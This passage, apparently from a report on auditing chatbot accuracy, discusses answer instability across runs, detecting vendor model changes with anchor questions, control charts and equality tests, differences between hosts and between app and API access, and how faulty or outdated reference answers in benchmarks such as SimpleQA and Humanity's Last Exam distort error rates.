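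In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores from five runs of the full question set differed by at most 1.6 percentage points for any combination of model and prompt. As the study warns, a model can be consistently wrong. The small range also doesn't show how scores would change with a different set of questions.

NIST uses a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. This can give narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. It can also reveal differences between tests with similar average scores. For example, AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument questions, results on any one table question were more consistent, but results varied more from one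 table question to another.

None of this guarantees that the pool of questions resembles what people ask. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite pool. The midterm auditors did not draw their questions at random from such a pool, and even Google's autocomplete suggestions reflect what people type into a search engine rather than a chatbot. Goyal and colleagues started from real posts but had to shorten them because Reddit Answers refused about 75% of the full posts.

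The mix of questions can matter more than any standard error in this section. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of common questions wrong and 30% of rare ones. An audit with equal numbers of each will find an error rate of 20%. But if 90% of the questions users ask are common, the error rate they encounter is 12%. More runs, or more questions in the same proportions, would only make the 20% estimate more precise. To correct it, the auditor needs to know how often people ask each type of question, and that information is in vendors' logs, which outsiders mostly can't see. Without it, the auditor can publish a separate rate for each type and let readers apply their own weights.

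### Should an unstable answer count as an error?

If an assistant gets a question wrong in three runs out of ten, averaging the runs counts the question as three-tenths of an error. This is correct if the audit is meant to measure the chance that a user who asks once gets a wrong answer. An extra penalty for instability would count the same wrong answers twice.

However, two assistants with the same average error rate can differ in a way that matters to users. For example, two invented assistants, T and U, both get 10% of answers wrong on average. T always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, while U gets each question in a fixed 20% wrong half the time and the rest always right.

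| | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Questions that can get a wrong answer | 10% | 20% |
| Questions on which two runs disagree | 0% | 10% |

A user of U who asks twice has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, whereas a user of T gets the same wrong answer again and may trust it more. But U can mislead people on twice as many questions, and it may tell two neighbours different things about the same election. Complaints about U are also harder to investigate, because the vendor may ask the same question and get a correct answer. Neither assistant is clearly better, so it makes sense to report instability alongside the error rate instead of merging the two. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists consistency as an aspect of reliability that average accuracy doesn't capture.

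An audit should always report accuracy alongside instability, because an assistant that is always wrong is perfectly stable. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. A task that succeeds or fails in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that alone is little reason to prefer them.

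Researchers also report the share of questions a system answers correctly in every run, but this figure depends on the number of runs. If a system has a 5% chance of answering a question wrongly in each run, it has a 77% chance of answering correctly in all of five runs and a 60% chance in all of ten. By contrast, the expected share of questions on which two runs disagree is the same however many runs the auditor makes.

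Both kinds of experiment need a definition of consistency. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals had been supported. In 2025 it was right 80% of the time on average, but "consistently" right on only 73% of the hypotheses. The announcement doesn't explain whether "consistently" means in all ten runs. It also reports that ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so much of its error came from a steady tendency to answer "true", which repeating the question would rarely have exposed.

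## Changes of version and differences between access routes

Repeating a question measures random variation only if the assistant stays the same between runs. Over weeks or months it often changes, because vendors replace models, rewrite their instructions and alter their servers, sometimes without telling anyone. The same brand of assistant can also give different answers on the same day through its consumer app and its API. An auditor who overlooks these differences may mistake them for random variation, or credit the vendor with an improvement that had another cause.

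### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the charity's 2026 benchmark. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

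Many of the answers were reliable. Recurring faults included presenting outdated information as current and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have changed version, but chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong in 10% of runs and never changes. The probability of a wrong answer one day and a right one the next is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Ten weeks of daily runs contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so an auditor should expect about six apparent corrections. After a real version change, the wrong answers would tend to stop on one date, probably for several questions at once. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, which should let outsiders look for such dates.

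The facts can change too. Some chatbots did not update their answers when a policy or figure changed, so the same answer could be right in the first week and wrong in the tenth.

### The 2024 election study

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They queried 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024, using 573 questions in 22 forms each, or 12,606 prompts. Some questions had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, while others concerned current events. Eight of the models had no web access, so news could not reach them.

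To compare so many free-text answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the distance between each day's embedding and the average embedding for that model and prompt. A lasting change in the answers shows up as a step in this distance.

The researchers found three step changes, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with a switch from the May version to the August version. They had requested "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI moves to newer versions as it releases them.

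Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two. The step on 3 September is especially odd because it appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day. The researchers had even requested fixed, dated versions of two of the Claude models. A cause in the researchers' own software seems at least as likely as a vendor update. They began querying a different Perplexity model on 3 September, so they may have changed other settings that day.

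The step also made little difference to the facts Claude stated, at least in the example they give. Before the step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict vote shares and said that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards it apologised, declined again and said that her nomination was not confirmed. Harris had won the nomination on 5 August, so the newer answer was still out of date. Monitoring only factual errors might therefore have missed a change that monitoring the wording would have detected.

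Between the steps, answers fluctuated irregularly even at temperature zero. The study's limit on answer length probably also hid some changes. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens. The models with web search often reached this limit before answering the question, so their truncated answers looked alike. Cen and colleagues believe this is why Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed steps without web search but not with it.

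### Retired models and late results

Vendors sometimes withdraw a model before anyone can check a result obtained with it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open-weight models by how consistently they listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. Sarkar accessed all eight through one commercial host. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the host had withdrawn four of the models.

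Much of the ranking was unstable anyway. Sarkar tested it with a bootstrap, which draws new sets of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and reranks the models on each set. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the nearly 10,000 usable sets. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The model in first place produced usable results on only three prompts. The top two have both been withdrawn, so nobody can run more prompts on the same service to decide between them.

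Sarkar could still re-examine much of the study because the testing software had saved 293 complete outputs. The re-examination undermined an earlier finding that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The software had stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged slower replies as failed connections. Sarkar considers this the most likely explanation for the apparent inaccessibility, but can't confirm it because the models are gone.

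Academic publication can take much longer than ten weeks. In April 2026, the journal *BMJ Open* published an audit of chatbots' health answers that used data from February 2025. In those 14 months, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and then GPT-5.5. The audit is still evidence about the chatbots of early 2025, but its ranking would have been little help to someone choosing a chatbot in April 2026. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing a dated preliminary result with the raw answers.

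### Anchor questions and control charts

An auditor can watch for changes by repeating a fixed set of anchor questions whose correct answers should stay the same during the audit. Factories have a similar problem with machines that gradually go out of adjustment, which they detect with control charts. They plot a measurement regularly and investigate when it falls outside limits calculated from a stable period.

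Suppose an auditor asks an assistant the same 100 anchor questions once a day, and over a stable month an average of 15% of the answers are wrong. Because the questions never change, only the within-question variance matters. If this averages 0.0475, the standard deviation of the daily error rate is √(0.0475/100), or 2.2 percentage points. Control limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average, here about 8.5% and 21.5%.

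The ordinary formula for a proportion, √(0.15 × 0.85/100), would give a standard error of 3.6 points and an upper limit of almost 26%, which is far too high. If the true error rate rose to 20%, a chart with that limit would take roughly half a year on average to give an alarm, while the correct chart would take about four days.

For smaller rises, a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is better because it adds up evidence from several days. Each day, the auditor subtracts 16.1 from the number of errors (the average of 15 plus half a standard deviation) and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. A total above 11, or about five standard deviations, is an alarm. Here is a week in which the assistant has become slightly worse:

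| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors out of 100 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Running total | 0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 13.4 |

No single day exceeds the ordinary limit of 21.5, but the running total passes 11 on day 7. With these settings, an assistant that never changed would cause a false alarm about once in 900 days.

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. The grader may have become stricter, which the auditor can check by regrading some old answers. A website that the assistant relies on may have changed. To detect faults in the testing software, the auditor can also run the same anchors on an open-weight model hosted on the auditor's own computers, where no vendor can alter it. If Cen and colleagues had included such a model, a sudden shift in its answers on 3 September would have pointed to their own software.

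### Testing whether two samples come from the same model

Error counts can miss a change of model, because two different models may make the same number of errors. Comparing the text of the answers is more sensitive. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from the API under test with a sample from a reference, which can be an authentic copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.

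Their preferred test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, character by character or token by token, and counts the matching positions. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as closely as two old answers resemble each other. The test statistic is

average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

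If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the result is 0.12. To check whether chance could produce this, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new samples and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If fewer than, say, 1% of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the two original samples probably came from different distributions.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which saves money by storing a model's weights less precisely.

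Later tests aim to need fewer queries. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare an API with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs locally. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Outsiders can't use this test on ChatGPT or Claude because they have no authentic copy of the models.

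Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made monitoring very cheap by sending only the letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the reply's possible first tokens. They did this hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each being one provider's service for one model. Their alarm rule, which resembled a control chart, compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a difference only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

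They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, so the 95% upper limit on their rate of detectable changes is about 3/6.9, or 0.43 per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and at least one of the 37 changes was probably a trivial relabelling of tokens. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

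Only 23% of working endpoints on the reseller OpenRouter returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the visible text. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a small update raises the model's internal score for one token by 0.05 relative to the other. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of runs to detect, but at temperature 0.01 it rises to 99%, which a few runs would reveal. To find such prompts, the researchers submit many random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. On most of the commercial APIs they tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

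These tests can detect changes that don't affect any fact in the answers, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the factual audit rather than evidence that accuracy has changed. They can also miss changes that matter. Consumer apps normally don't let users set the temperature or see token probabilities, so auditors of apps are mostly limited to asking anchor questions and comparing whole answers.

Faults that affect only some requests are particularly hard to find with anchors. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault doubled a 15% error rate on the affected requests, the overall rate would rise by only 2.4 percentage points. The CUSUM chart above would typically need more than a week to detect that increase.

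### One open model on several hosts

When several companies host the same open-weight model, its answers can differ from one company to another. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, whereas chance alone should have flagged fewer than one. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together.

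Outputs can differ in text without differing in accuracy. On a coding test, the size of the textual difference explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy directly in August 2025 and found that scores for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b depended on the host. Microsoft traced its own low score to server software that did not apply the requested level of reasoning effort. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes a tool that compares how well the models use software tools on other hosts and on its own service.

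Resellers are another possible source of error because they may pass a request to any of several hosts. ISD's midterm audit accessed five of its six models through OpenRouter. For a model with several hosts, such as DeepSeek's, the auditor should record which host handled each request. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test of resellers.

### What an app adds to an API

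An API gives an auditor fairly direct access to a model. A consumer app adds the vendor's hidden instructions, which can change while the model stays the same. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X in three incidents. The vendor blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who tested Grok only through its API could have missed all three.

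The app may also search the web automatically, while an API user often has to turn search on or build it. Cen and colleagues built their own by connecting three models to Google Search, so their results apply to that setup rather than to any vendor's product. An app may have access to the user's approximate location, which matters for questions like Full Fact's, where the correct answer can differ between Scotland and England. It may also draw on earlier conversations, and it may have safeguards that block some answers or direct the user to an official website.

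Any of these additions could raise or lower the error rate. Web search, for example, can supply a new deadline the model never learned, or a false story it would not otherwise have repeated.

Auditors often choose the API for practical reasons. Cen and colleagues used it, although they acknowledged that chatbot apps would have been more representative of what voters see. The apps limited the number of questions, and it was difficult to stop past chats from influencing new answers. The researchers would have had to create new accounts every day.

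### Disputes over API tests

Vendors have been objecting to API tests since at least 2024. Early that year, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the test in which experts rated about half of the election answers inaccurate. The organisers collected the answers from five models through APIs. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that the public would use a different product to ask about elections. The objection was reasonable for Meta's own chatbot, but the test was still relevant to chatbots that other companies could build on Llama 2.

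Full Fact had a similar dispute in August 2026, over a trial separate from its daily benchmark. Since February, its reporters had been asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about false claims through their APIs, just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked".

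Google's retest is a direct comparison of a kind, but besides the app, the model may also have changed, and Full Fact had published its articles by then. In the second round of the trial, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to reject an AI-generated image of Earth that they had first accepted as real. The later date could therefore explain some of the improvement Google saw. The 2026 dispute over Claude's election answers did not settle the question either, because the auditor gave no figures.

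An auditor could run a controlled comparison without much difficulty by putting the same 200 questions to the app and the API five times each over the same few days, alternating between them and hiding the route from the grader. With a within-question variance of 0.0475 for both, the standard error of the difference on those questions would be √(2 × 0.0475/(200 × 5)), or about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to detect a gap of 3 or 4 points. To find out whether the model or the app's additions caused a gap, the auditor would also need the vendor to confirm that both routes used the same model version.

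### What an auditor must record

Most of the unexplained results above would be easier to interpret with better records. At a minimum, an auditor should keep the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date and time of every run | Others can compare a jump in errors with known releases and news events |
| Product, subscription tier and access route | The app and the API may differ in instructions, search and safeguards |
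| Model name requested, version reported and host | A general name such as "gpt-4o" can move to a new version |
| Search, memory, location, temperature, reasoning effort and any added instructions | Each can change the answers of the same model |
| Length limits, timeouts and retries in the testing software | Limits of 128 tokens and 60 seconds probably distorted two of the studies above |
| Every complete reply, including refusals and failures | Others can regrade the answers after the vendor retires the model |
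| A dated log of changes to the questions, software and grader | A step in the results may come from the auditor's side |
| Anchor results from the start, middle and end of the audit | They show whether the product was stable during the test |

Outsiders cannot get some of this information. Full Fact could not tell which model versions people were using in the apps, and Sarkar could not verify that the host was running the models it named. Sarkar notes that an unannounced revision under an unchanged name would have looked just like random variation. In such cases, the auditor should write "not disclosed" instead of guessing the version from the vendor's latest announcement.

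If the anchors show a change partway through an audit, the auditor should report the two periods separately. For example, if an assistant's error rate was 12% before an update and 18% after it, the average over two equally long periods would be 15%, which was not the error rate of either version.

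## Reference answers and their errors

When an assistant contradicts the reference answer, an auditor normally marks the assistant wrong. But the reference answer, or key, may be wrong, out of date or only one of several correct answers. Analytical laboratories have a similar problem with the materials they use to check their instruments, and have standard ways of dealing with it.

### How producers certify a reference material

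A laboratory that measures lead in water can check its instrument on a bottle of water whose lead content is known. The water is a certified reference material if it comes with a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty and its traceability. ISO 17034 sets the requirements for producers. ISO 33405, which replaced ISO Guide 35 in 2024, explains how to make the measurements.

The producer first determines the material's lead content (characterisation), often by asking several laboratories to measure it with independent methods. Like the organiser of a proficiency-testing round, it also checks that the bottles are alike (homogeneity) and that their content doesn't change in storage (stability). Each measurement must be traceable, through an unbroken chain of calibrations, to a recognised standard such as the kilogram.

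Suppose the standard uncertainties from characterisation, differences between bottles and changes in storage are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.06 micrograms per litre. The combined uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.05² + 0.06²), or about 0.11. Producers usually double this to get a range with about 95% confidence, so the certificate might read "10.00 ± 0.22 micrograms per litre" and give an expiry date.

Each property has a rough equivalent for a factual question:

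| Property | Bottle of water | Factual question | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Independent methods give the same concentration | Researchers working separately find the same answer | Their sources may all repeat one mistake |
| Homogeneity | Every bottle has the same concentration | Everyone who asks has the same correct answer | People may read the question differently or live under different rules |
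| Stability | The concentration changes slowly, if at all | The answer stays true until the expiry date | A law can change overnight |
| Traceability | Calibrations lead back to the kilogram | Documents lead back to whoever decides or records the fact | Many facts have no such authority |
| Uncertainty | ± 0.22 micrograms per litre | The probability that the key is wrong | A wrong name or date has no "±" |

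The last row matters most for an error rate. Errors in lead measurements partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, but a wrong key usually adds to an assistant's error count, so wrong keys tend to raise the measured error rate. ISO's separate guidance for reference materials with qualitative properties, such as the species a sample comes from, is a closer model for most facts (ISO 33406).

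### What audits of answer keys have found

OpenAI characterised the answers in SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, in a similar way. One trainer wrote each question and its answer, and a second trainer answered the question independently (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

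A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Fifteen were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's. The other 28 questions, 2.8% of the sample (95% range 1.9% to 4.0%), were faulty. Some were ambiguous, some had more than one correct answer, and for others reputable sources disagreed. For example, two websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The true rate could be higher, because this check can't detect a mistake that all three trainers copied from the same page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

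Google was therefore right to object that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers. But Oumi used the same test in October and February, so these errors are unlikely to explain the 6-point rise in the accuracy of AI Overviews. They could account for up to about a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi still marked wrong in February.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the test to 1,000 questions. They removed most of the others for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as repetition (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded). When they compared sources for the 1,218 questions that then remained, they dropped 101 as ambiguous or as having conflicting answers, and 44 because the sources disagreed about a number. Together, these were 12% of the 1,218, four times OpenAI's estimate.

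Selection probably explains part of the difference. Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong, and models tend to "fail" questions with bad keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have bad keys, and a model fails all 30 plus half of the other 970. Keeping only the failures leaves 515 questions, 5.8% of which have bad keys.

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, selected questions even more strictly, rejecting those that leading models could answer, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according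 to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The error rate for an answer key depends on how many experts have to object, as the makers' own later check showed. A revision of the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), puts expert disagreement at 18% for a similar group of subjects, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough.

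In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed the whole test. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73% of questions that were revised or classed as uncertain don't all have bad keys. The test results allow a better estimate. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and about 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only set. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had such a change, although some changes only corrected notation.

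| | Original HLE | Revised HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The revision hardly affected the ranking, but it changed the gaps between scores. GPT-5.2 was 5.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the original test and 3.5 points behind on the revised one. The reviewers used AI models' answers as evidence, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. However, experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen model gained no more than most of its rivals.

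One revised question was about a technique in which one model checks words proposed by another. It asked what fraction of the proposals the first model would accept if the two were identical. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding on real chips can make identical models differ slightly. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, though a computer hardware expert might still defend the old key.

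*AI Model Evaluations* by Artificial Analysis now lists HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, among its tests. The refinement has presumably removed many faulty reference answers, but only a new check of a random sample would show how many remain.

Easier tests also have faulty answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined samples from 15 older tests that models had almost mastered. The researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They found faults in 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in up to 30% of the reading-comprehension questions. In most of the 15 tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to faulty questions or keys. The other failures were real. On most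 of the tests, no model got full marks even after the researchers had corrected or removed the faulty questions, so developers were only partly right to dismiss the last few errors as noise.

### Why bad keys matter more as assistants improve

Let *k* be the share of bad keys and *e* the assistant's true error rate. If the grader marks the assistant wrong on every question with a bad key, the measured error rate is

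*k* + (1 − *k*) × *e*

With 3% of keys bad, this gives:

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of marked errors that involve a bad key |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 7% |
| 15% | 17.6% | 17% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 38% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 61% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, an assistant that is always right scores only 97%, and one with a true error rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 4.9%, more than double. The wrong reference answers hardly matter for an assistant that is wrong 40% of the time.

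An auditor can't just subtract 3 points from every result, because assistants may differ on the questions with bad keys. Suppose assistant A gets 1% of the questions with correct keys wrong and answers all the questions with bad keys correctly. Assistant B gets 2% of the questions with correct keys wrong and repeats the key's mistake on half of the others, perhaps because it relies on the same faulty web page. A's measured error rate is 4.0%, but its true rate is 1.0%. B's measured and true rates are both 3.4%, so the bad keys have reversed the ranking.

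*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to report errors in reference answers. The researchers, at the UK Health Security Agency, built a multiple-choice test of more than 8,000 questions on public health guidance and had experts check a random 800. The experts judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid (95% range 4.1% to 7.3%). Most of these had two equally good options, so a well-informed model would match the key on about half of them. The researchers therefore put the highest achievable score at about 97%. GPT-4.5 scored 92.5%, so faulty questions could account for up to 3 of its 7.5 points of error.

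Better assistants also make answer keys less work to check. If an assistant disagrees with the key on 5% of 1,000 questions, an expert has 50 disputes to settle. The auditor should add a random sample of the questions on which every assistant agreed with the key, because Vendrow and colleagues' method can't find mistakes that all the models share. If the expert checks 100 of these and finds no faults, up to about 3% of the reference answers in that group could still be bad. The auditor also has to apply every correction to all the assistants, because corrections can only raise a vendor's score if it can dispute only its own failures.

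### CitizenQuery-UK

Writing and checking keys by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them with a model. The largest British example is CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about government services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, collected 2,781 pages from the government website gov.uk. A Qwen model wrote nine questions and answers for each page, imitating the style of posts on forums such as Reddit. It wrote the questions in the voices of invented users who differed in age, education, income and region. The researchers then removed pairs with technical faults.

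Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice, and the researchers used their comments to improve the instructions to the model. This was a sensible way to find recurring problems, but it is weak evidence that the whole set is reliable. Even if 100 randomly chosen pairs had contained no errors, up to about 3% of the answers, or 660, could still be wrong. The scoring method nevertheless treats each reference answer as a perfect statement of the official facts.

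A pass rate also depends on what the reviewers had to check. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading text affects models, reviewers passed 149 of 150 items. They were told to assume the source facts were correct, so the result shows that the items followed the intended design but not that the answers were true.

Most models did well on CitizenQuery-UK, but each had a long tail of very low scores. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 out of 1 but a mean of 0.81. If 15% of its answers scored 0 and the rest 0.96, the mean would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.34, close to the published 0.81 and 0.33. So roughly one answer in seven may have failed almost completely.

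Majithia and colleagues conclude that models fail unpredictably, which makes them hard to trust. That may well be true, but a bad reference answer would produce the same low score. Seven of the 11 models answered the same 7,355 questions, so the researchers could compare the lowest scores question by question. The first thing to check would be the reference answer if all seven models scored near zero on a question, and the model if only one did.

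### Answers that expire, vary by place or are in dispute

OpenAI kept SimpleQA stable by excluding facts that change. A trainer could not ask who a television character's partner was without specifying the season. This rule works, but it excludes most of what people need to know about deadlines, benefits and prices. CitizenQuery-UK includes such questions. Its makers expect the answers to start going out of date almost immediately and plan regular updates.

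If 1% of answers change each month, about 6% of the keys will be out of date after six months. These keys penalise an assistant that finds the new rule through web search and reward one that repeats the old rule from its training data. An audit that uses them could therefore rank the more outdated assistant first.

The correct answer can depend on place as much as on time. Harris and colleagues removed questions based on withdrawn guidance, but most of their documents relate to England, and health guidance can differ in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. If neither the question nor the key specifies a place, the key can contain the same error that Full Fact found in chatbots' answers, where rules for one part of the UK are presented as applying to all of it.

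When experts or good sources disagree, researchers often remove the question. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) instead moves ambiguous items from fact-checking tests into a separate set and corrects plainly wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues similarly kept their 689 uncertain questions and recorded what expertise each would need. Keeping such questions in a separate set is better than deleting them, because people ask chatbots about disputed subjects, and an audit that omits them may make assistants look more reliable than they are.

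The reference answer can include some disputes. For Nixon's retirement, it could list both dates and their sources. The auditor would decide in advance whether an assistant that confidently gives one date is correct or only partly correct. A false claim doesn't become a dispute just because many people repeat it, so the auditor also needs to specify which sources count.

### Partial answers and abstentions

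Numeric reference answers need a stated tolerance. SimpleQA's original grading instructions required an answer to match the key to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each number. For the longitude of Lilongwe, which is 33.7738, they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

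Other answers need separate lists of required and optional facts. An auditor can reasonably count important omissions as faults, as ISD did, or count only factual errors, as Forum AI did. Graders can apply either rule consistently only if the answer key identifies the details that matter.

The software that Majithia and colleagues use to detect abstentions also counts replies that reject a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it. The accuracy score then excludes these replies, so an assistant may get no credit for correctly telling a user that the benefit they asked about does not exist.

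The researchers also adjusted the instructions so that reference answers would not refer people to other authorities unnecessarily. This makes the answers easier to grade, but "ask your local council" is sometimes the best answer. The Open Data Institute, where Majithia works, argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions like these. An answer key should therefore specify, for each question, whether declining to answer is correct, neutral or wrong.

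### Contamination and secret questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, or an assistant may find them through web search. Researchers call this contamination. If an assistant has learned the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 15% of the others wrong, its measured error rate is 12%.

Scale AI, which helped make HLE, used models with web search to flag questions whose answers were easy to find. Its staff checked the flagged questions by hand, removed those that a search could easily answer and replaced some from a reserve pool. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its composite index "to prevent gaming". It still lists HLE-Diamond as a public test.

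Some auditors divide their questions into public and private sets. Majithia and colleagues released three sets and held back a fourth, and Harris and colleagues kept about 4,000 unused questions as a possible reserve. If the public and private sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen some of them. With 1,000 questions in each set and an error rate of 15%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 1.6 percentage points, so this comparison will miss mild contamination.

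New questions are another defence. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese certification exams, which older models can't have seen in training. But new questions have had the least checking. Human reviewers caught errors in early versions, where the software had treated conditions in a problem as answer options and copied "continued on the next page" into the text.

Keeping reference answers secret makes outside checks much harder. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find faults in HLE because its makers had published the answers. Otherwise, the bad keys might still be lowering every model's score without outsiders knowing. An auditor can compromise by publishing a random tenth of the questions with their sources. If outsiders found three bad keys among 100 published questions, the 95% range for the share of bad keys in the whole set would be 1.0% to 8.5%, which is wide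 but much better than an unsupported assurance.

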